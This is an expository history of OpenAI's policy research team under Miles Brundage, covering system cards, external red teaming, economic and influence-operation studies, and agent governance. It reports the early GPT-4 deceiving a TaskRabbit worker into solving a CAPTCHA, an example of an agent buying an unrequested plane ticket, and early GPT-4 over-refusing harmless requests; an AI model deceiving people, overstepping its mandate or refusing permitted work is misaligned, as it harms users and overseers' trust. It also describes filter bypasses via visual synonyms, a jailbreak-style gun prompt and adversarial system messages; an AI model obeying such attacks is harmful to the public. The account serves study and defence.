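# OpenAI's policy research team under Miles Brundage, 2021 to 2024

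## How OpenAI organised its policy work after Jack Clark left

OpenAI's policy research team studied the effects of the company's AI models and advised on how to release and govern them. Miles Brundage led the team from about 2021, first as Head of Policy Research and later as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Brundage left in October 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team and spread its members across other groups.

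The team did only part of OpenAI's policy work. A separate group, global affairs, represented the company to governments. Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official, ran that group for most of the period. Outsiders could easily confuse the two because people in both described their work as "policy", and because a single small team had done both jobs until the end of 2020.

### The team before 2021

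Jack Clark's first career was in technical journalism, and he later became OpenAI's Policy Director, according to the biography on his website. Entrepreneur reports that he first worked on strategy and communications there. In February 2019, he and two colleagues, Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell, discussed their work on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an episode titled *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Clark called himself a translator and estimated that he spent maybe half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers. Brundage and Askell produced most of the underlying ideas and occasionally spoke to policymakers themselves. Clark contrasted this with the usual corporate arrangement, in which a lobbyist or former politician talks to a technologist at head office and neither ends up as well informed as they could be.

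The three recorded the interview on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent passages. OpenAI feared misuse, so it published only a small version at first, then larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November 2019. This method came to be called staged release. Brundage, then a research scientist on the policy team, helped devise the release strategy, according to Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI*.

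On the podcast, Brundage pointed out that researchers had held back models and code before. He thought OpenAI's decision was new because it explicitly gave misuse as the reason, and because OpenAI announced it openly so that other labs would debate it and perhaps adopt the same norm. He was worried partly because GPT-2 could write far faster than any person. Clark compared OpenAI to a lawnmower maker that opens its press campaign by admitting that the mower leaks a little oil.

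People who took part still disagree about what the episode meant. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Brundage accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" in a new post on its approach to safety. He objected that this approach inclined the company to release models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He also defended the GPT-2 release against the charge of excessive caution, maintaining that it was an early case of iterative deployment, OpenAI's later policy of releasing successive models and learning about safety from their real use. Clark's retrospective, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, was more rueful. Clark compared predicting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where one can be right about what is coming and still get the timing wrong. Willison noted that by then, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost about $20. Whoever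 is right about the danger, the policy researchers had helped decide how to release the model rather than only commenting on it afterwards.

Clark left at the end of 2020. On 29 December OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues", but it did not name Clark. Six days later Clark (2021) wrote in *Import AI 230*, an issue of his newsletter, that he had also left "to work on something new with some colleagues". He was one of the seven co-founders of the new company, Anthropic, which is now one of OpenAI's chief competitors. Askell apparently left in February 2021, according to LinkedIn dates that a contributor collected in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Brundage, who had appeared with Clark and Askell on the 2019 podcast, stayed at OpenAI.

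### Brundage's promotion

Brundage had come to OpenAI in 2018 from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Earlier he had spent two years at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for advanced energy research. Brundage lists his OpenAI posts in order on his website (research scientist on the policy team, Head of Policy Research, Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness) but not the dates he changed roles.

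The public evidence supports January 2021 only as a reasonable guess for when Brundage became Head of Policy Research. An online profile, *Miles Brundage*, gives that date, which would fit with Clark's departure. But the profile is unreliable on his job titles and dates, since it has him holding this title until October 2024 and omits his AGI readiness post. A firmer date is 2 August 2022, when he appeared under the title on a data science podcast.

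Clark was Policy Director and did the government work himself. Brundage's title, "Head of Policy Research", was narrower, and by August 2022 another team handled government work, so he was not simply Clark's successor.

### Research on one side, governments on the other

In SuperDataScience's podcast *A.I. Policy at OpenAI* (2022), Brundage described policy research as something like "an internal think tank". His team worked with outside experts and OpenAI's product and research staff to find out how people might use a model to cause harm, deliberately or by accident. It then looked for remedies, such as better training data, content filters and rules about what customers could do. The findings informed OpenAI's product policies and its "efforts to talk to governments", which he said a separate public policy team handled.

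One of Brundage's examples was about DALL·E 2, a model that makes images from text descriptions. At first OpenAI let users upload a photograph of themselves and alter it. It later concluded that this was among the riskier features, because a user could upload somebody else's photograph and show that person in a bad situation. By August 2022 users could make realistic pictures of imaginary people but not generate or edit pictures of real ones. Brundage said "we" throughout, so the example shows the kind of question his team handled but not who made the final decision.

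Brundage also explained where the research raised questions that only governments could settle. He judged a model on how capable it was, who had access to it, and how well its safeguards prevented misuse. DALL·E 2 was very capable and its user base was growing fast, but it came with strict limits. Models that anyone could download were weaker but had almost no limits. He expected that somebody would eventually offer strong capabilities to everyone with few safeguards, and no product rule at OpenAI could prevent that. This was part of his case for having a public policy team.

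The boundary between policy research and advocacy was less clear in writing. In a recruitment advert, *Policy Research Scientist, Geopolitics*, OpenAI made the policy research team responsible for understanding the company's impact on the world and recommending the best policies "at OpenAI and elsewhere". It defined policies to include laws, industry norms and safety requirements. The researchers could therefore recommend legislation, although presenting OpenAI's position to legislators was a different job.

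No public account seems to give a date or a reason for the separation of the two functions. An undated biography on the OECD's website, *Irene Solaiman*, describes Solaiman as leading public policy at OpenAI and working with policymakers, so a distinct public policy role may have existed before Makanju arrived. Growth could explain the change, since OpenAI had begun selling access to its models in 2020 and governments were taking more interest in AI, but this is an inference. Nothing in the public record points to a quarrel between researchers and government specialists.

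Makanju joined in September 2021, according to BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper. She had spent eight years in the Obama administration. Her posts there included director for Russia at the National Security Council and adviser on Europe and Eurasia to then Vice President Joe Biden, according to Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Anna Makanju*. She had since worked on technology regulation at Facebook and SpaceX, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Anna Makanju*. Her career was much closer to the conventional one that Clark had contrasted with his own in 2019.

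Anna Makanju's first title at OpenAI is uncertain. By 2023 she was Vice President of Global Affairs, "leading the company's policy and engagement strategy", according to *Anna Makanju*, the Obama Foundation's biography of her for a conference that year. According to a news report from August 2024, she had held that post for three years, which would mean since she joined, but the reporter may have counted her whole time at the company.

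Reporting lines are even less clear. In its December 2020 announcement, OpenAI put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, with safety as a key part of the role. *OpenAI leadership team update* (Altman, 2022) then announced Murati as chief technology officer and described the duties of several other executives. Neither post assigns responsibility for policy to anyone. Brundage thanked his managers when he left but did not name them.

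Global affairs grew from three people at the start of 2023 to 35 by June 2024, and OpenAI wanted 50 by the end of that year, according to Financial Times figures repeated in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bolsters Lobbying Arm Amid Regulatory Pressure*. There is no comparable count for policy research. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage mentions "the dozens of people" he had managed, but that covers his whole time at the company and gives little indication of how many worked for him at once.

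### The sub-teams

Staff members have described at least three smaller groups under Brundage, of which the geopolitics team is the best documented. Husan Chahal, one of its researchers, placed it within the broader policy research team and said its work informed both OpenAI and outsiders with a stake in advanced AI. Sarah Shoker writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that she joined OpenAI in 2021, led the geopolitics team for about three years, and moved through two other teams before leaving in June 2025. She studied the effect of AGI on international security and global stability, according to her Lawfare biography.

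In the recruitment advert, OpenAI said it wanted a researcher to study how rival states might react to its advances and which confidence-building measures (steps that states take to reassure one another) might encourage trust between them. The researcher would also examine whether the regimes that limit the spread of weapons held lessons for monitoring AGI. They would have a remit to publish and be free to work with outside scholars. They would also explain harms and benefits to decision-makers at OpenAI and develop ways to make its models safer.

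Pamela Mishkin led a second group, which worked on economic research. According to Brundage's farewell post, until shortly before he left it was a sub-team of AGI Readiness, the team he ran in his last role at OpenAI. It then moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist.

Rosie Campbell ran the third group, Policy Frontiers. She had joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for its API, the service through which outside developers use its models, and later moved to policy research. In her biography for a Roots of Progress Institute writing fellowship, *Rosie Campbell*, she described the group's aim as anticipating "neglected but important AI policy issues". Her examples were the governance of AI agents, the effect of AI on how people form beliefs, and the ethics of digital minds. These were not obvious priorities for a company launching products, and a government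 relations office would have had little reason to take them up.

Some staff moved towards working with governments. Yonadav Shavit, for example, started as a technical policy researcher and later joined the national security policy team. There he led OpenAI's dealings with the American and British government bodies that test AI models, according to *Yonadav Shavit (Yo)*, his biography from the research training programme MATS.

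### Global affairs under Lehane

OpenAI's global affairs work changed in 2024. Chris Lehane, a political strategist who had worked in the Clinton White House and run policy at Airbnb, joined the company in late April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024). OpenAI had disclosed $340,000 of federal lobbying in the first quarter of that year. Reuters' *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports* (2024) reported at the end of August that Lehane was vice president of global policy. Accounts that say he joined in August have mistaken the date of this news for his start date.

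Makanju became Vice President of Global Impact in the same reorganisation, to widen access to OpenAI's technology around the world. *OpenAI Appoints Political Veteran Chris Lehane as Head of Global Policy* (Agarwal, 2024) reports that she would keep working with Lehane on policy and remain a main contact for governments. A spokeswoman said the change was meant to scale up the departments involved. The reorganisation came about two months before Brundage left, but nothing on record connects the two.

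Lehane's part of the company kept growing. OpenAI tripled its Washington policy team to 12 people as it prepared for the second Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI expands DC numbers as they expect friendlier reception by Trump administration*. In September 2026 global affairs added three senior people to work on state policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). Global affairs had also gained authority over economic research, which began on the research side. Chatterji, who took over the economic research team, came to report to Lehane, by then chief global affairs officer, according to a WIRED report that Gizmodo summarised.

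Makanju eventually moved to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit arm. Bret Taylor announced in March 2026, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, that she would join in mid-April as Head of AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy, helping charities and similar groups use AI.

### What the formal structure leaves open

Titles, biographies and job adverts establish that OpenAI had a research team with its own head, a separate office for governments, and sub-teams with their own subjects. They are much weaker evidence of who had influence. A biography describes Makanju as leading the company's policy strategy, and a job advert describes Brundage's team as recommending the best policies for OpenAI. Neither shows whose view prevailed when the two differed, and a duty to brief decision-makers does not prove that they took the advice.

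Shoker formally led the team working on AI and international security, but by her own account she was a researcher whom colleagues often asked for "feedback" (her quotation marks) on the rules for military use. OpenAI banned all military use when she arrived in 2021 and dropped the ban in 2024, replacing it with wording she considers short on specifics. Her job title doesn't show whether she argued for or against the change, or whether she had any effect on it.

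## What the release documents show about the team's work

In his farewell post, Brundage credited his team with starting OpenAI's external red teaming and driving its first several system cards. In external red teaming, outside experts probe a model for harmful or unexpected behaviour, usually before release. A system card is a document OpenAI publishes with a model, describing the model's risks, OpenAI's tests and the safeguards. The author lists, acknowledgements and dates in the release documents offer at least a partial check on both claims. They support Brundage's account well for 2022 and less clearly after that.

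### The Codex hazard analysis

Before it used outside testers, OpenAI assessed Codex, a model that writes computer code, with a method from safety engineering. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the assessment. Brundage was one of the paper's five authors, and Pamela Mishkin, who led the economics group under him, was one of its two primary authors. OpenAI had already published the main findings in July 2021, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, and some of those findings drew on its preparations for releasing the commercial version of Codex.

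A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could cause harm and rates each one. Engineers usually start with a fair idea of how their machine fails. Nobody had that for Codex, so Khlaaf and colleagues first tested what it could do. It coped with two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more, and it could not turn the requirements for a large system, such as an aircraft, into working code. They then gave each hazard a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The combination determined what OpenAI should do about it. Three of their sample hazards came out like this:

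| Hazard | Rating before controls | Examples of controls | Rating after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps someone build a weapon or aerospace system | 1E: acceptable with management review | Rate limits | 3E: acceptable with management review |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | Usage rules, blocking some outputs | 2C: upper management accepts or rejects the risk |
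| Codex adds new bugs to code that already has some | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | Security tools, targeted training | 2C: upper management accepts or rejects the risk |

A 2B rating means stopping to fix the problem at once, whereas a 2C rating lets executives choose to accept it. So in this framework the researchers rated the risks, and upper management decided whether to accept the more serious ones that remained. Khlaaf and colleagues offered the table as an illustration, and it doesn't record what OpenAI's management decided. The likelihoods were also partly matters of judgment, because there was little data on models like Codex.

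### Lessons from misuse

OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* on 3 March 2022, when it had been selling access to its models for almost two years. Brundage is listed first of the post's eight authors. The list also includes Mishkin and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, so the post was not the work of policy research alone.

The main finding was that people often misused the models in ways other than those OpenAI had feared most. OpenAI had built its guidelines and detection systems around dangers such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex. It then caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including writing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

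OpenAI capped the length of what GPT-3 could produce because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study found that the caps had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk.

The authors were fairly frank about other mistakes. OpenAI at first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research artifact, so it filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It was also slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

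OpenAI mentioned in the same post that it was discussing these problems with other companies. In June 2022 it published best practices for deploying language models with two of them, Cohere and AI21 Labs. The advice was general: prohibit misuse, reduce unintentional harm, and work with people outside the company. Its subject overlaps heavily with that of the March post, so the same people probably worked on both, but a joint corporate statement is poor evidence of which team drafted it.

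### DALL·E 2 and the first outside testers

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the start of the company's external red teaming to DALL·E 2, which OpenAI previewed in April 2022. It treats the earlier risk assessments of GPT-3 and Codex as groundwork. It credits the DALL·E 2 system card, titled "Risks and Limitations", to Mishkin, Lama Ahmad, Brundage, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry.

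This is the best evidence for Brundage's claim because the short list includes both him and Mishkin, and the card comes from the same launch as the first external red teaming.

OpenAI let some companies use GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still probing it for bias. An article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, quotes Sandhini Agarwal, a researcher on the policy team, as saying that commercial use and this research had so far happened in parallel, and that "maybe that should change for future models". Her remark may help explain why OpenAI changed the practice with DALL·E 2.

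The outside testers got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures by using visual synonyms, which are descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden ones. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI strengthened the defences before deploying the system.

OpenAI expanded access to DALL·E 2 slowly. By 18 May 2022 the first users had made over 3 million images, and OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 more people a week, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). OpenAI's systems had flagged 0.05 percent of images as possible violations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant but who is responsible anyway*.

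OpenAI later changed how the model handled prompts that don't specify race or gender, such as "firefighter." OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that, in the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

The system card also warned that the launch itself carried a risk, because even a harmless preview could prompt others to invest more in similar technology.

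### How a red-teaming exercise runs

In the exercise Ahmad and colleagues describe, OpenAI staff first decide what to test, because they have seen the early results and know which new abilities to expect. Ideally they write down a hypothesis for each area about who might harm whom, and how. Then they recruit people who know the field. For GPT-4 they prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. For DALL·E 3, a later image model, they were more concerned with misinformation and bias.

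Next, they choose which version of the model to test. An early version without safeguards can show what the model is capable of, but it is awkward to work with, and the findings may be out of date by launch. A nearly finished version lets testers attack the safeguards.

OpenAI also gives the testers instructions, which are open-ended if it wants to discover unknown risks and more specific if it has a particular threat in mind. Some testers use the API, some use the product, and others use a special screen that shows several outputs side by side.

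Testers usually write up their findings in a set format. They record the prompt, the response, the kind of problem, how serious it is, and sometimes their reasons for the rating. OpenAI's staff then compare the findings with the company's rules. Sometimes no rule covers the case, and the staff have to write one or decide that the model should behave differently.

The last step is to turn the findings into tests that OpenAI can easily repeat without the experts. Red teamers working on DALL·E 3 found gaps in how it handled misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many prompts similar to some of theirs. It then used GPT-4 as a classifier to check whether the system refused or adequately rewrote each bad request before generating an image.

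### GPT-4, from early model to release

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 took part. The card compares an early version of the model that had few safeguards with the version OpenAI launched.

One of the prompts was written to look like a page from a gun rights forum. It asked for websites selling unlicensed guns, told the model to ignore the legalities, and ended with the first words of an answer for the model to continue. The early version named sites and added that some sellers might be scammers or undercover agents. The launched version refused and recommended following local gun laws.

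In between, OpenAI had trained the model to refuse such requests. The training data included prompts written by red teamers, users and models. A copy of GPT-4 graded each response against a written rubric, classifying it as, for example, a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe answer.

During training, OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests. It also rewarded the model for not refusing harmless ones, because the early version had tended to refuse too much. OpenAI does not trace the gun prompt through these steps, so the link between individual testers' findings and specific fixes is known only in general terms.

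OpenAI acknowledges that it picked its examples by hand, but its measurements also show improvement. GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5 did. But some of the fixes were weak. When a tester asked for a program that calculates attractiveness from gender and race, the launched version still offered one, with a caveat.

OpenAI described its safeguards as limited and, in some cases, brittle. A system message, which sets the model's role before a conversation starts, could still defeat them if it was adversarial. The testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries and tended to have degrees or industry experience. OpenAI had also built and tested the safeguards mostly in English.

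Another weakness was that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested only earlier versions of GPT-4, not the final model. ARC found that these versions could not copy themselves and gather resources without human help, although in one test the model persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have a vision impairment. The final model was better at some of the relevant skills, and ARC could not fine-tune the versions it had. OpenAI conceded that judging the released model reliably would require further experiments.

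Ahmad and colleagues also describe limits of red teaming itself. It is expensive, its results become outdated as models change, and it can harm testers who spend their days with disturbing material. A newly discovered way of breaking a model is also dangerous information. As models improve, testers need more expertise to recognise a dangerous answer. They also want outsiders to set thresholds for the risks that red teaming uncovers, which OpenAI's own staff could not do.

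### Who did the work on GPT-4

OpenAI credited Agarwal and Krueger as co-leads of the GPT-4 system card and Ahmad as lead for expert red teaming. Mishkin led the evaluations of economic impact and overreliance (users trusting the model too much), and Brundage worked with her on overreliance. Sarah Shoker, who led the geopolitics team, was the only person credited with red teaming on weapons proliferation and national security. Anna Makanju, the head of global affairs, was listed under communications, which fits the division between the two groups.

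People from policy research held several of the main roles, but OpenAI credited 42 people with the GPT-4 system card and the analysis of broader impacts, including alignment researchers and the head of trust and safety. The credits list people by task rather than by team, so they don't establish who reported to Brundage. "Driving" seems a fair word for his team's part in the DALL·E 2 card, and a defensible one for GPT-4 if it isn't taken to mean that the team worked alone.

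The release documents after GPT-4 contain less evidence of the team's work. OpenAI continued the practice in its *GPT-4V System Card* (2023), on the version of GPT-4 that can interpret images, and in its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which links back to the DALL·E 2 card. Ahmad and colleagues cite both under the company's name alone. Mishkin was a co-author of their 2024 paper, and they thanked Brundage, who had left OpenAI the month before, for advice.

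The GPT-4 card also shows a launch decision that departed from the research. OpenAI worried that the launch would intensify competition between AI developers and so lower safety standards, which was one reason it spent six months on safety work first. It also recruited forecasters with good track records to predict the effects of different launch plans. They predicted that waiting a further six months would reduce this risk, as would a quieter publicity campaign than GPT-3 had.

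OpenAI published the forecast and launched without the further delay. Shoker was one of four staff members credited for this forecasting. A forecast is not a recommendation, and the executives had other factors to weigh, but here good access to the company's plans did not determine when it launched.

### The internal review board

OpenAI also had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. Very little about it is public, and there seems to be no evidence that the policy research team had a seat on it. The team's risk assessments would have been relevant to the board's reviews, so the board may have read them, but that is only an inference.

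The board came up in court in May 2026, when Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that Murati said Altman had once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Harrison Dupré includes no response from OpenAI and does not say which model it was or whether it skipped the review. If Murati is right, Altman was willing to mislead a senior colleague about whether a model needed the review, and better risk assessments would not have prevented that.

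### The 2025 dispute over GPT-2

The documents also clarify the argument over the staged release of GPT-2. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the post that Brundage attacked in March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, today's systems are useful mainly as practice, and it makes sense to treat them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had taken this approach to GPT-2. It now expects progress to be continuous, so it tries to make the next system safe by learning from the use of the current one.

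Brundage replied that none of the caution was based on expecting a sudden jump. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as calling the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He added that many security experts had thanked the company at the time. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

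Brundage has the better case on the motive. OpenAI's stated reason in 2019 was concern about misuse, and it gave the same reason in the 2025 post. People can worry about automated propaganda without believing in sudden AGI. In its March 2022 post, OpenAI also presented GPT-2 as part of its continuing research on misuse, and it described a routine of starting with few users, studying what they did and then widening access.

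But calling GPT-2's staged release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment is too strong. OpenAI ran GPT-3 and DALL·E 2 on its own servers, where it could watch for misuse, adjust a filter or close an account. People could download GPT-2, and after that OpenAI could not see what they did with it or take it back. The staged release gave everyone time to study the smaller versions, but OpenAI learned much less from it about real use, and learning from real use is the point of iterative deployment.

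The 2019 decision was also partly practice, since Brundage hoped then that other labs would debate it and perhaps copy it. That doesn't require a belief in sudden AGI, but it is fairly close to what OpenAI described.

OpenAI has a better argument about the size of the danger, because much of the misuse it later caught was not what it had feared most. But it learned this by releasing GPT-3 under restrictions, so the finding is a weak argument against them.

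Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always meet this condition. Staged release depends less on it, since a company can hold back the strongest version of any model, however much that model differs from the previous one.

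## What the team published on economics, misuse and regulation

In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss what GPT-3 could do and how widespread use of such models might affect society. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarised the discussion, which covered disinformation, bias and the automation of jobs.

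Over the next three years, members of the team studied several of these questions with outside researchers. The system cards and the Codex hazard analysis had dealt with OpenAI's own models, while the later papers covered the labour market, propaganda and eventually the rules that every leading AI developer should have to follow.

### Which work language models could speed up

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock examined how much of Americans' work could be done faster with a language model. Mishkin, the corresponding author, was in Brundage's economics group. Eloundou and Manning also worked at OpenAI, and Rock was at the University of Pennsylvania. The title means that generative pre-trained transformers, the models behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies, like printing or the steam engine.

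They started from O*NET, a database that breaks 1,016 American occupations down into 19,265 tasks. For each task, the raters had to judge whether a language model would let a person finish it in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. They had three main options:

- E0: no, or only with worse results.
- E1: yes, with a tool like ChatGPT alone.
- E2: not with such a tool alone, but yes with extra software that somebody could build on top of the model.

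Eloundou and colleagues then calculated three scores for each occupation. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of its tasks with those ratings, the scores are:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

An occupation with ten equally important tasks, two rated E1 and four rated E2, would have an α of 0.2, a β of 0.4 and a ζ of 0.6. Most published results use β, which gives E2 tasks half weight because someone has to invest in the software first.

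The researchers rated the clearly physical activities, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI rated the other activities and some of the tasks. An early version of GPT-4 rated every task, using instructions that the researchers had adjusted to bring its answers closer to human ones.

The human raters and GPT-4 agreed 80.8 percent of the time on whether a task was E1. They would have agreed about 75 percent of the time by chance, because each put only about 15 percent of tasks in that category. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22 for E1, but 0.65 when E1 and E2 were counted together. The ratings are therefore a better guide to whether language models could help with a task at all than to whether ChatGPT alone could.

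On the β measure, about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. Workers could do about 15 percent of all tasks much faster with a language model alone. With additional software, the share rose to 47 percent in the human ratings and 56 percent in GPT-4's ratings.

Most of the exposure came from software not yet built. By the human ratings, 3 percent of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the model alone, and counting all the possible software in full raised that to 49 percent. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, as did those that rely on writing and programming. Manufacturing, farming and mining were less exposed.

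Exposure measures whether a task could take less time, so none of this is a forecast of job losses. An employer might use the saved time to cut staff, produce more or improve the work. Eloundou and colleagues didn't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them, and they didn't predict when firms would adopt the technology. Regulation, cost and habit can keep people doing a task that a machine could speed up.

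The scores have other weaknesses. The human raters knew language models well but mostly had no experience of the occupations they were judging. The method also assumes that a job is the sum of its listed tasks, and the researchers conceded that their analysis largely fails if this is wrong. Barbers scored reasonably high on exposure, which the researchers found curious and attributed to not weighting tasks by importance.

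### Propaganda written by language models

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) examines how language models might change covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It came out of a year of work by OpenAI, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Stanford Internet Observatory. The six authors included Girish Sastry of OpenAI, who had worked on the DALL·E 2 system card, and Matthew Gentzel, an OpenAI contractor. Brundage took part in the study's October 2021 workshop, where 30 experts discussed the threat and possible defences.

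The study was mostly a forecast, based on the workshop and existing research. Its main prediction was that cheaper text would let more people run campaigns and make propaganda-for-hire firms more competitive. Campaigns would also be harder to detect. Investigators had often caught fake accounts because the accounts all posted the same text, but a model can write a different message for each one. Chatbots that argue with people one at a time were a newer possibility.

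There was already some evidence for this. A Harvard medical student had submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. Other researchers sent 7,132 American state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators replied to both kinds equally often on some topics, and only slightly less often to the GPT-3 emails on others.

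Goldstein and colleagues reasoned that a propagandist needs four things: a capable model, access to it, a way to spread the text and an audience that believes it. Defenders can intervene at each stage.

Developers can build models that are more factual or train them on data that leaves a detectable trace in their output. Governments can control access to the hardware needed to build them. AI companies can restrict how customers use their models and agree on norms for releasing them. Social media platforms can limit the spread of AI-generated text by working with AI companies to identify it, or by requiring proof that an account belongs to a person. Schools and other institutions can teach people to judge what they read.

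OpenAI could do something about the first two stages, but much less about the others. Even its control over access had gaps. A marketing firm that secretly sells propaganda may also have legitimate reasons to use a model, so the provider will probably give it access. Propagandists can also use models that anyone can download. One researcher had trained such a model on posts from 4chan, a notoriously offensive message board, and used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there.

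Goldstein and colleagues did not endorse any particular defence. They thought some were socially unworkable, others needed technical breakthroughs, and many would work only if AI companies, platforms and governments cooperated.

### Who is responsible for an AI agent

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which OpenAI published in 2023, sets out how developers, businesses and users could keep AI agents safe. These systems pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The lead authors were Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and Brundage, and the contributors included Mishkin and Rosie Campbell of Policy Frontiers.

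"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The company that developed the model could have made it more reliable, and the company that built the shopping agent could have required approval for purchases. The user could have refused to let it spend money, and the airline could have required human consent.

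Since each of them can blame the others, none has a strong incentive to prevent the mistake. Shavit and colleagues therefore wanted at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. They proposed that society agree on basic practices for each party, so that after an accident it would be clear who had fallen short. They offered seven as a start:

| Practice | Reason | Difficulty |
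|---|---|---|
| Test whether the agent suits the task | Rare errors add up over many steps | Tests cannot cover every real situation |
| Limit its actions and require approval for some | Some mistakes are irreversible | Busy users may approve everything |
| Give it cautious default behaviour | Users never state all their preferences | Too many questions make it tiresome to use |
| Show users its reasoning and actions | Users can spot errors and step in | The stated reasoning may not be the real reasoning |
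| Have a second AI monitor it | People cannot read everything it does | One malicious input may fool both systems |
| Make it traceable to its user | People are less likely to misuse it if others can identify them | Criminals will try to forge the identification |
| Make sure people can shut it down | This is the last defence when others fail | Stopping halfway can itself cause harm |

If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time.

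Shavit and colleagues argued that good practice by individual firms would not prevent every problem. A software company might use unreliable coding agents because it believes its competitors do, and all of them could end up with insecure products. Many agents built on similar models could also fail together. If a bank's loan chatbot fails 1 percent of the time, a few employees can handle those cases, but not if every copy fails at once. They also expected agents to expose more jobs to automation than earlier systems, because agents can adapt to unexpected conditions and gather the context they need.

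The paper has a long list of open questions and does not yet make strong recommendations on how to assign legal accountability.

### The case for regulating frontier AI

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues were much more willing to call for government action. They defined frontier AI models as highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI were among the six main authors. Brundage contributed, as did Shavit, then an OpenAI contractor.

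They thought ordinary product rules would not be enough, for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what it has made. Safeguards on a widely used model are hard to make reliable. And anyone who steals, copies or downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Rules that apply only after a model has caused harm would come too late.

The researchers wanted governments to help develop safety standards, require companies to give regulators information, and make sure companies complied. At a minimum, developers would have to test for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine the model, base decisions about its release on the risk, and keep checking for problems afterwards. A developer that could not reduce a remaining severe risk with enough confidence should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

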